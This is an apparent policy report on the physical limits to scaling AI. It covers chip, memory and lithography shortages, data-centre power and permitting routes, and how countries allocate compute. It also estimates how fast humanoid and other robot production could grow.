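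An AI chip combines advanced logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which stores data next to the logic and delivers it quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that the shortage has moved from one component to another since 2024. In late 2024 and early 2025, TSMC couldn't package enough chips. It expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the main shortage during 2025. Packaging is still tight but improving. Cortex Advisory (2026) cites an estimate that TSMC's shortfall would shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026.

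Memory production is harder to expand because high-bandwidth memory needs three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory for the same amount of storage. Prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to start production, so the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. War in the Middle East has added a smaller risk, because chip factories cool their equipment with helium and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before strikes damaged its plants.

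By 2028 or 2029, AI chip production may be limited by the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon and are made only by ASML. In March 2026 the chip analyst Dylan Patel calculated that producing a gigawatt of chips in a year takes about three and a half of these machines. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers (discs of silicon) of the most advanced logic, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. Other logic and memory raise the total to about 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives roughly 590,000 passes a year.

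Chipmakers owned 250 to 300 EUV machines when Patel made the calculation, and he expected about 700 by 2030. Those 700 could make 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else, but phones, computers and other products need many of them. Europe 2031 starts from the same 700 machines and assumes that half their capacity goes to AI, which would produce 390 to 430 GW between 2026 and 2031. A total of 370 GW is therefore possible but leaves little to spare.

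Money alone won't quickly produce more ASML machines. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors with what Patel guessed was fewer than 1,000 specialists, and other parts have equally narrow supply chains. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months. Patel also thought suppliers were expanding too slowly because they doubted the demand, though they seem to doubt it less now. ASML's chief executive said in October 2026 that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to raise 2028 capacity by more than the 30% it had already promised (IBTimes Australia, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026).

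Few countries can do much about lithography, though the Netherlands and Germany could help train the specialists. Most have to buy finished chips, and four American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A buyer needs a signed delivery date from one of these companies or from a cloud provider that already has one. Factories are running close to capacity, so Europe 2031 assumes that additional chips for Europe would mostly be diverted from elsewhere.

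### Building and running the data centre

Construction is the quickest of the physical steps. The largest AI sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Quartz (2026) reported that five sites of at least a gigawatt were due to open in 2026, and that xAI planned to bring the fastest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, to that size in 12 months. These are American projects with very large budgets, so a ministry building its first large site should allow longer.

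Installing a data centre's racks, cooling and networks typically takes about 150 days after the roof is finished. Epoch AI uses that figure to estimate opening dates from satellite images. If signs of cooling and power equipment appear later than the estimated date, it waits for them. A ministry can check contractors' progress the same way.

AI data centres also strain the grid more than ordinary ones, because thousands of chips start and stop together and can change a site's demand by more than half its capacity within a second. Operators smooth these swings with batteries, which can support the wider network at other times. Operators can also save electricity on cooling. Older sites use 50 to 70% more electricity than their computers need, while the best large sites use only 10 to 20% more. The work is complete when the site can draw the power it reserved and its chips are busy. A government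 can ask operators to report available power and chip use every month.

### Comparing the faster routes

Faster permits don't let a project open sooner if it still has to wait for a grid connection. Suppose a permit takes 4 years and construction takes another 2. The developer can apply for a grid connection and order transformers at the start, and the connection takes 7 years and the transformers 2.5. A special zone that cuts the permit to 6 months would shorten permitting and construction from 6 years to 2.5, but the project would still wait 7 years for the grid connection.

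| Route | Years until the site has power | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary site | 7 | Grid connection |
| Special zone with fast permits | 7 | Grid connection |
| Old industrial site with a connection | 6 | Permit, then construction |
| Special zone with its own gas turbines | 5 | Turbine delivery |
| Special zone on an old industrial site | 2.5 | Construction and transformers |

In this case, where the grid is the slowest step, fast permits alone save no time, reusing an old grid connection alone saves one year, and doing both saves four and a half years. Starting every step at once may also mean paying for equipment before the permit arrives, so a government may have to promise to buy transformers that a project can't use.

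CFG recommends this combination. Its "special compute zones" would have a single permit office, and planners would put them first at coal plants that are about to close, many of which have grid connections of 500 to 1,000 megawatts. Greece is already redeveloping former lignite mines as data-centre and solar sites. Zones also cost the public little, since private companies decide whether to build there. But the number of suitable plants is limited. The additional 34 GW in the 15% target would take up 34 plants with 1,000-megawatt connections, or 68 with 500-megawatt connections. When a plant closes, the country also needs new electricity sources, both to replace its output and to supply the data centre.

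CFG suggests on-site generation because it lets developers avoid the grid queue. The IEA is more sceptical, at least about gas. It calculates that a site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70% more turbine capacity than the data centre uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Developers must also wait for the turbines, for which orders rose 70% in 2025. They have proposed 70 GW of on-site power but are building only 5.6 GW, according to the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in*. Solar panels and batteries avoid the turbine queue but need a lot of land and, in northern winters, a backup. On-site power is more useful for supplying a data centre until its grid connection is ready than for replacing that connection.

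Renting capacity abroad is the fastest option for small amounts. In 2025 a customer spending less than about $30 million could often start within days, and distance hardly affects the service. Renting also limits the loss if a government overestimates its needs. It works less well for secret or sensitive data, and the foreign provider or its government could cut off access. At the scale of gigawatts, the provider would also have to build a data centre and would face the same shortages. Countries that can't build large sites can also run smaller models on phones, cars and office servers, as participants in an Atlantic Council (2026) discussion suggested.

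For most countries, a sensible plan is to rent computing capacity now, open old industrial sites to data centres over the next three years, and start on new power lines immediately. If work on the lines is delayed, they will be finished too late to supply anything built in the early 2030s.

### How it goes wrong

Many announced projects are never built. Europe 2031 warns that its estimate of 21 GW for Europe in 2031 includes projects that companies have only announced. If companies built only half of the growth forecast after 2026, Europe would have about 11.5 GW, or 3% of the forecast world total. China has cancelled a large number of data centres. In the Middle East, the planned gigawatt-scale sites are about ten times as large as all the region's existing data centres. An early warning sign is an announced project with no deposit with the grid operator, no transformer order and no cleared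 land. The IEA checked satellite images of American data centres planned with their own gas power, and found that land clearing or construction had started at only about a fifth of them.

A country can also have chips or data centres but lack the electricity to run them. Digital Realty, a large data-centre company, applied in 2019 to build a site in Santa Clara, California. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that the building was still an empty shell waiting for full power, and that Stack Infrastructure's nearby 48-megawatt site was also vacant. The city's utility had not yet upgraded its network. Officials can spot this problem years ahead by comparing the date the utility expects to finish its upgrade with the date the developer expects to finish the building.

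Securing power without chips is a less costly mistake than securing chips without power, because homes and factories can use the electricity. Other customers may still have to pay for a line or substation that nobody uses. IFP proposes that data-centre developers pay into an insurance pool to cover those costs if a promised site never opens. An early sign of the problem is a developer with a grid agreement but no delivery date for chips.

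Local opposition has become a serious obstacle in the United States. It blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and IFP counts at least dozens in the first quarter of 2026. New York has paused permits for very large data centres, and Texas has halted new grid approvals until it completes an audit. Residents often worry about electricity bills. The IEA's November outlook found no clear relationship so far between data-centre growth and prices, but bills can rise if the grid operator spreads the cost of upgrades over all customers. Crowded first hearings and proposals for a ban in neighbouring districts are warning signs of opposition. It is usually too late to start discussing benefits by the time the council votes. IFP suggests putting zones only in communities that volunteer, in return for enforceable commitments such as direct payments, school funding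 or apprenticeships. It also wants the government to pay for independent advisers so that small towns can negotiate with large companies on equal terms.

Finally, chips become outdated while they sit in storage. If the work new chips do per watt improves by 30 to 40% a year, chips stored for two years do only 50 to 60% as much work per watt as new ones. The gap can be larger for particular uses. Patel estimated that one generation of Nvidia chips ran some large models about 20 times as fast as the generation before. Chips should therefore arrive after the power does, but the memory shortage pushes buyers to order early. A buyer can reduce the risk by negotiating the right to postpone delivery, switch to a newer chip or install the chips temporarily at another site that has power. The early sign of this problem is that the date for power keeps slipping while the chip delivery date stays fixed.

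## Deciding who gets to use the compute

A few American companies currently decide what most of the world's AI chips work on. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the total, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022.

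### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The owners often rent their chips to someone else. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the hardware they use. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

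| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five developers used 6.1 million chips in total. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and they used 51%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the developers' combined share was probably under half. Smaller AI companies, models that anyone can download, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements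 on social media probably use much of the rest.

AI developers' share of the world's compute is likely to grow. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. A government that plans to rent compute in 2030 could then be competing for the remainder. Anthropic has already rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor SpaceX.

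### Why estimates of China's share differ

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to the customs data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Other estimates of China's share run from 5% to 15%, partly because they use different units. Europe 2031 gives China about 5% of the world's compute in H100-equivalents but 11.5% in gigawatts, which implies that China's chips do about 40% as much computing per watt as everyone else's. Gigawatts are the better unit for planning power lines, and H100-equivalents are better for comparing how much AI each country can run.

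The 5% also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Adding the central estimate would raise China's share to about 9%, close to the customs figure.

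Counting compute by location can also give a different result from counting it by owner. When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, ownership figures count them as the cloud company's. When Epoch AI counted large clusters of AI chips by location in May 2025, China had 15%. Many rich countries have little compute within their borders. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* found in a 2023 pilot study that 13 member countries hosted public cloud services suitable for training advanced models, and another 4 hosted services suitable only for running them. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre can regulate it, but the company still chooses the customers.

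Even H100-equivalents are a rough measure. The unit compares chips by the maximum number of 8-bit operations (low-precision arithmetic common in AI) they can do per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. But running AI agents also depends on memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. A ministry that buys chips for running agents should therefore test them on that work instead of comparing their 8-bit figures.

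### What training takes from other users

In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half for serving users. Many of the same chips can do either job, so while they are training the next model, factories, laboratories and public offices can't use them. OpenAI has already closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business tools, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Even Google, which owns more compute than anyone else, has internal disputes over it. The researcher Noam Shazeer told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's allocation in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

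Training can still be worth the lost work if the next model is much more efficient. Suppose a country has enough chips to run 9,000 AI workers, and a national AI developer takes half the chips for back-to-back three-month training runs. If each new model does twice as much work per chip, everyone else has 4,500 AI workers during the first run, 9,000 during the second and 18,000 during the third. They make up the lost work halfway through the third run. If each model does only 20% more work per chip, they get back to 9,000 only in the fifth run and make up the lost work only in the eighth, almost two years after the start.

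A country that can use models trained elsewhere benefits from them without giving up its own chips to train them, so it has little reason to train leading models itself unless it expects to lose access to foreign ones. Companies that train leading models have a strong reason to keep more compute for research during a takeoff, because it speeds up the software feedback loop. Governments may want to limit that research for safety reasons, but the freed chips help the rest of the economy only if others can use them.

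### How many AI workers 100 megawatts supports

OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents ran on 1.9 gigawatts, or about 90,000 per 100 megawatts. The 90% range for OpenAI gives 66,000 to 115,000 per 100 megawatts. As a rough check, an H100 draws up to 700 watts and a data centre uses about twice the rated power of its chips, so 100 megawatts could run about 71,000 actual H100s. OpenAI's figure is higher because most of its computing came from newer chips that do more per watt. The check isn't independent, since Epoch AI worked out the number of chips from the power.

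100 megawatts supports 90,000 AI workers (copies of a model working continuously) if each needs one H100-equivalent, or 9,000 if each needs ten. Working all 168 hours of the week, 9,000 AI workers put in as many hours as 38,000 employees working about 40 hours each, though the AI workers don't necessarily get as much done.

The number of chips needed per AI worker is very uncertain. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents it then used to serve customers. A digital worker does as much as a person working an eight-hour day, but only on tasks that AI can perform.

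Epoch AI started from the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced each day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. But in software tests GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which would make it equal to between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get an estimate of 7 million people, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million.

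Seven million digital workers is about 15 per chip, or 1.3 million on 100 megawatts. Another method divides the available computing power by an estimate of what the human brain does. It gives only about 100,000 workers, or one for every five chips, which is about 19,000 on 100 megawatts. A small country with 1.3 million AI workers could give every public office as many as it could supervise, but with 19,000, officials would have to choose between hospitals, permit offices and laboratories. Harder work also takes more chips, so estimates based on simple tasks may be too high for it.

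### Ways of sharing it out

Governments can leave the choice to the market or influence it in several ways. Most countries will use more than one.

| Method | Who comes first | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | Those who can pay most and commit for longest | Buyers hoard chips and leave them idle |
| Public allocation | Applicants whom officials approve | Experienced applicants win, or approved hours are few |
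| State-owned machines | Users whom the ministry chooses | The machine arrives late or is too small |
| Reserved share in private data centres | Domestic customers | Reserved chips stand idle, or owners buy their way out |
| Contract with a foreign provider | Whoever holds the contract | The provider or its government withdraws access |

**Market price.** Charging a market price discourages waste and doesn't require a committee to allocate compute. But it favours customers with money over customers whose work would benefit the public. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026) ("Suffocated start-ups"). At the March price, an AI worker that needs ten chips costs $23.50 an hour, which a London law firm can afford more easily than a district hospital in India. By October 2026, a newer chip, the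 H200, cost 160% more to rent than in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

Cloud companies also ration by order size. In April 2026 Microsoft would rent out Blackwell chips, a more recent Nvidia generation, only to customers who took at least 1,000 for a year, which would cost roughly $36 million at that month's market price of about $4 an hour per chip. Microsoft could also take the chips back if they stood idle for a few hours. Hoarding is a problem, though its extent is unclear. Cast AI, which sells software for reducing cloud bills, found that 95% of the AI chip capacity reserved by thousands of organisations was idle. Exame attributes this to companies buying too much for fear of losing access later. Buyers can also pool their orders. The start-up investor Y Combinator set up a shared cluster in July 2026, after one of its companies spent two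 months unable to find a contract for 120 chips.

**Public allocation.** India has one of the largest programmes. The IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (a little over $1 billion), lists privately owned chips on a government portal, where start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for time at a subsidised price. More than 38,000 chips were available in 2026 at about 65 rupees an hour, well below international prices, according to Singh in *India's AI compute race*.

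By August 2026 the Indian government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million chip-hours (ANI, *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). The pool's 38,000 chips would supply 333 million hours if they ran all year, so the approved total equals about ten days of capacity. It is only slightly more than the 8.8 million hours in Microsoft's smallest Blackwell contract. The total may leave out the 20 teams that the government chose to build Indian models, so actual use could be higher.

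Business Standard reported in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that Indian AI companies were struggling to find chips, memory and power. It also reported that the private suppliers were likely to offer capacity to global firms, in *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Listing a chip on a portal doesn't reserve it, and suppliers have a reason to sell elsewhere when world prices rise. A government can spot this problem by publishing the number of chips listed alongside the hours that projects use each month.

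The choice of users is also contentious. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies and 27 to researchers, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*. The count doesn't show how many hours each group received, so it doesn't prove favouritism. Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research company told Singh that a first-come-first-served system could favour institutions that are already good at writing proposals. He would give some researchers a basic allowance with little paperwork, and give start-ups more once they had shown results. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY would give the chips to a few strong teams, because training a leading model takes many at once. Subbarao's approach suits a country that wants many people to use AI, and Balaji's suits one that wants to build its own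 models.

**State-owned machines.** A government that owns its machines can reassign them in an emergency without asking a supplier. By August 2026, India had also ordered an AI system rated at 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion operations a second. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the system equals about 550 H100s if its rating refers to 8-bit operations, or about 1,100 if it refers to more precise 16-bit operations. Both figures are less than 3% of the portal's pool, so a minister who announces a machine's exaflops should also say how many users it can serve.

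Owning machines is less flexible than renting them. The World Bank's *Compute* notes that owners can't easily add capacity when demand jumps and must replace their hardware often. Few poorer countries own such machines. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's people but about 1% of the capacity of the 500 most powerful supercomputers.

**Reserved shares.** Brazil passed a law in September 2026 that gives data-centre companies tax breaks if they reserve capacity for the country. Under the scheme, called Redata, a company must offer the domestic market at least 10% of the capacity it installs through the scheme, or 8% in the poorer North and Northeast and in the Centre-West. It can sell this share or give it free to scientific institutions and public bodies, according to TNOnline's *Senado aprova projeto para atrair 'boom' de datas centers no Brasil*. Agência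 Brasil's *Senado aprova projeto que cria incentivos para data centers no Brasil* (2026) reports that Redata will cost the government about 5.2 billion reais (roughly $1 billion) in lost tax revenue in 2026, and about 1 billion reais in each of the next two years.

A 100-megawatt site would have to reserve 10 megawatts, or about 9,000 H100-equivalents if its chips were like OpenAI's. But a bank could buy all of it, because the law doesn't put hospitals or laboratories first. A company may not export its reserved share or use it itself even if no Brazilian customer wants it, so chips could stand idle during a global shortage. It can escape the obligation by investing an extra 10% of the value of its tax-free equipment in Brazilian research and development. That would cost about as much as the reserved tenth of the equipment, so most companies would probably keep the reservation unless they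 wanted to do the research anyway. Civil-society groups object that servers on Brazilian soil don't make the country independent if it lacks its own technology and control over its data. The law took effect too recently for its results to be known. The official gazette published it on 16 September, according to Senado Notícias' *Lei de incentivo à instalação de data centers é sancionada* (2026).

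**Contracts with foreign providers.** Most countries already depend on foreign cloud providers, and the United States accounts for about 87% of the world's cloud exports, according to the World Bank. Access to foreign chips can change quickly, as it did for China. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American export controls, and China bought almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for further sales. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports itself. The chips already in China kept working, whereas access to rented ones might have been cut off. Renting can also get around a ban, though, because American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in other countries that they couldn't import.

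Commercial problems are probably more common than political ones. The American start-up Arcee lost a deal for compute when its partner's data centre fell behind schedule. Cloud companies now often demand multi-year contracts and up to 30% of the price in advance, so a customer whose provider fails may also have money tied up in the contract. A government can ask for a guaranteed amount of capacity, a long notice period and a refund if the chips arrive late. It can also keep its data and software in a form that another provider can run, and test the move once a year.

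A country needs some AI chips within its own borders for services that can't wait. A 5-megawatt site with about 4,500 H100-equivalents would run 450 AI workers at ten chips each, which might be enough to keep ambulance dispatch and grid control going while officials find another provider.

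## Preparing factories to build robots at scale

AI workers can plan a warehouse's deliveries or find the fault in a pump, but a person or a robot has to move the boxes and replace the pump. If better AI lets robots do most of that work, the number of robots will limit how much gets done, because a company can copy a program onto a million machines in a day but has to manufacture each machine.

### The robots that factories use now

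Factories used 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. The IFR defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine, usually an arm, that moves along three or more axes.

| | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers |
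|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| World | Over 600,000 | +11% | 152 |

The last column comes from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026). China installs more robots than all other countries together but has fewer per worker than the United States, because it has roughly 120 million manufacturing workers. To match South Korea's density, China would need almost 13 million robots, more than twice the world's current total.

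The makers of ordinary robots are not planning for a takeoff. The IFR expects installations to grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, installations would take ten years to double.

The most automated plants also rely on ordinary robots. Xiaomi's electric-car factory in Beijing uses hundreds of them to automate about 91% of its assembly processes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الصين تراهن على «الروبوتات البشرية» قبل نضج السوق* ("China bets on humanoid robots before the market matures"). The carmaker Geely has tested humanoids for sorting materials and moving boxes, but arms and automated vehicles still do the main jobs on its lines. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has used robots to build robots since 2001, and parts of its factory can run for up to 30 days without supervision.

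Such lines work because engineers decide in advance where every part will be. Humanoids and other mobile robots appeal to manufacturers because they might work in places designed for people, which have stairs and doors, and where objects may be in unexpected positions.

### How many robots the world makes

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They started with output in 2025 and the trend since 2022.

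| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | 3.5 years |

If output of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months, the world would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that projection, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They consider the trend for quadrupeds more reliable, because customers use them for inspection and security. Chinese makers, led by Unitree, have cut quadruped prices to more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest models now cost about $1,600.

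Growth in humanoid shipments seems to be slowing slightly in 2026. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) ("Counterpoint: global humanoid shipments pass 16,000 in Q3"). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Estimates for 2025 are 16,000 to 20,000, so shipments would be doubling every seven to eight months. In July, China's industry ministry said it expected the country to build more than 100,000 this year, which now looks unlikely.

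### What happened in past emergencies

Denain and Rivière next looked at how much production sped up when war created sudden demand. They compared the annual multiplier (one year's output divided by the previous year's) before and after each shock. The last column below is the multiplier after the shock divided by the multiplier before it.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
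| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| World production of FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They took 1.4 to 2.2 as the typical range, which covers every case except rubber and drones. Rubber grew faster because the industry barely existed at the start, and it still took four years to build even with ample government money. FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, have the lowest multiplier, but manufacturers started in small workshops and were eventually making more than 2 million drones a year without purpose-built factories.

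Output of quadruped robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. A 1.4- to 2.2-fold speed-up would raise that to 3.2- to 5.1-fold, so output would double every five to seven months. For drones, robot arms and wheeled robots, Denain and Rivière estimate a doubling every 10 to 16 months.

It is hard to know whether robot production would grow faster or slower than production did in these cases. Machines that could replace much of the world's manual labour would attract far more money than artillery shells. But wartime governments could order car companies to stop making cars, while a peacetime government would have to persuade them. Wartime production also fell sharply once demand disappeared, leaving the companies that had expanded with plants they no longer needed.

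### Building or converting a plant

A new robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 months with an unlimited budget, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Khaleej Times, reports that Lingyi iTech, a Chinese components supplier, took four months to go from planning to production at a robot plant in Beijing and credited the city government's help.

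Preparing a robot factory involves installing and testing precision equipment and working out the production process, as well as putting up the building. Converting an existing plant saves less time in China than in the West, where a car factory can switch products in 6 to 10 months. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville, Kentucky, to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Car plants are good candidates for conversion because they make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, close to the 0.09 humanoids per square foot that Denain and Rivière expect from a robot factory.

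Converting factories to make humanoids could take longer, because nobody has much experience making them in large numbers. In July 2026 Tesla was still installing the first production lines for its Optimus humanoid in the building in Fremont, California, where it used to make two car models. Elon Musk called Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made", according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

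Most assembly jobs don't need advanced skills, so a company can train staff while it builds the plant. It needs a smaller group of experienced engineers much earlier, to design the line and solve its first problems. A government can help by keeping a list of plants that are closing or half empty, with their floor area, power supply and remaining workforce. A plant's conversion is complete when it has made robots at the planned rate for several months and customers aren't returning them.

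### What a million humanoids a year would take

If factories make 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, making a million a year requires about 11 million square feet. That is roughly two factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, or four the size of Ford's in Louisville. Scaling down Denain and Rivière's figures for a larger programme gives about 4,000 workers to build the factories and 4,000 to 12,000 to run them.

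The floor area is a rough figure because it is based on RoboFab, the Oregon factory of the humanoid maker Agility. RoboFab has 70,000 square feet and makes 150 to 500 robots a year. Its target is 10,000 a year, and Denain and Rivière assumed it would reach 60% of that. For comparison, the new Liuzhou plant of UBTECH, one of China's largest humanoid makers, covers 14,000 square metres and can make 10,000 humanoids a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). That is 0.07 robots a year per square foot, so making a million a year at the same density would need 15 million square feet.

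Both figures could fall if plants ran longer hours. UBTECH's line finishes a robot every 10 minutes, so it needs 1,667 hours to make 10,000, less than a year of single shifts. Running day and night, it could make about 50,000 a year if it had the parts.

The staffing estimate may be too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same ratio of staff to floor area, making a million humanoids a year would take about 80,000 people. Large plants should need fewer people per robot, but a country that trains only 4,000 could easily run short.

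Parts are a bigger constraint. Each major joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a gearbox between the motor and the joint. Electric motors spin fast with little turning force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Planetary reducers are used in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, cycloidal reducers often in elbows, and compact strain wave reducers in wrists and fingers. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has 6 planetary and 4 cycloidal reducers, and the number of strain wave reducers works out at about 12.

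| Part | Needed for 1 million humanoids | Share of current world output |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 6 million | 200% |
| Cycloidal reducers | 4 million | 200% |
| Strain wave reducers | About 12 million | 100% |
| Torque sensors | | 80% |
| High-resolution encoders (position sensors) | | 80% |
| Planetary roller screws | | 67% |
| Servo motors | | 22% |

Batteries, cameras and bearings wouldn't be a problem, because other industries already buy them in enormous quantities.

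The world makes 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids if no one else bought any. Supplying a million humanoids a year as well as existing customers would take 9 million planetary and 6 million cycloidal reducers. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current expansion plans. On that path it would reach three times its current level in 2029, so a Chinese company could start building its factory in 2028 and still have to wait for reducers.

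Reducers are much easier to make than AI chips. Their tolerances are measured in micrometres instead of nanometres, and their factories don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers also accept low margins, and they can improve designs quickly because they work close to the companies that assemble robots. But according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, suppliers of many of the most expensive humanoid parts are still at an early stage of large-scale production.

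The design of the hands could change all these numbers. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (powered joints) in each hand. If other makers copied it, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers, including tiny ones that existing suppliers may not be able to make in quantity. Warehouse and light factory work may not require such hands, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers.

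A government that wants to act early gets more for its money by spending on reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, than on assembly lines. It could guarantee to buy a set number of reducers each year for five years, which would let a supplier borrow to expand. If humanoid robots disappointed, makers of ordinary robotic arms could use many of the same gearboxes.

### Output by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these constraints in a scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027. They assume the world will be making 200,000 humanoids a year by then. That is plausible, since it would require production to double about every ten months from the third quarter of 2026. Applying the wartime speed-ups to the next three years gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

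Their final range is lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the factories open on time. More than 15 million would require unusually favorable conditions and probably simpler hands. Their central estimate for quadrupeds is 8 to 15 million a year. For drones, which depend less on special factories, 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable.

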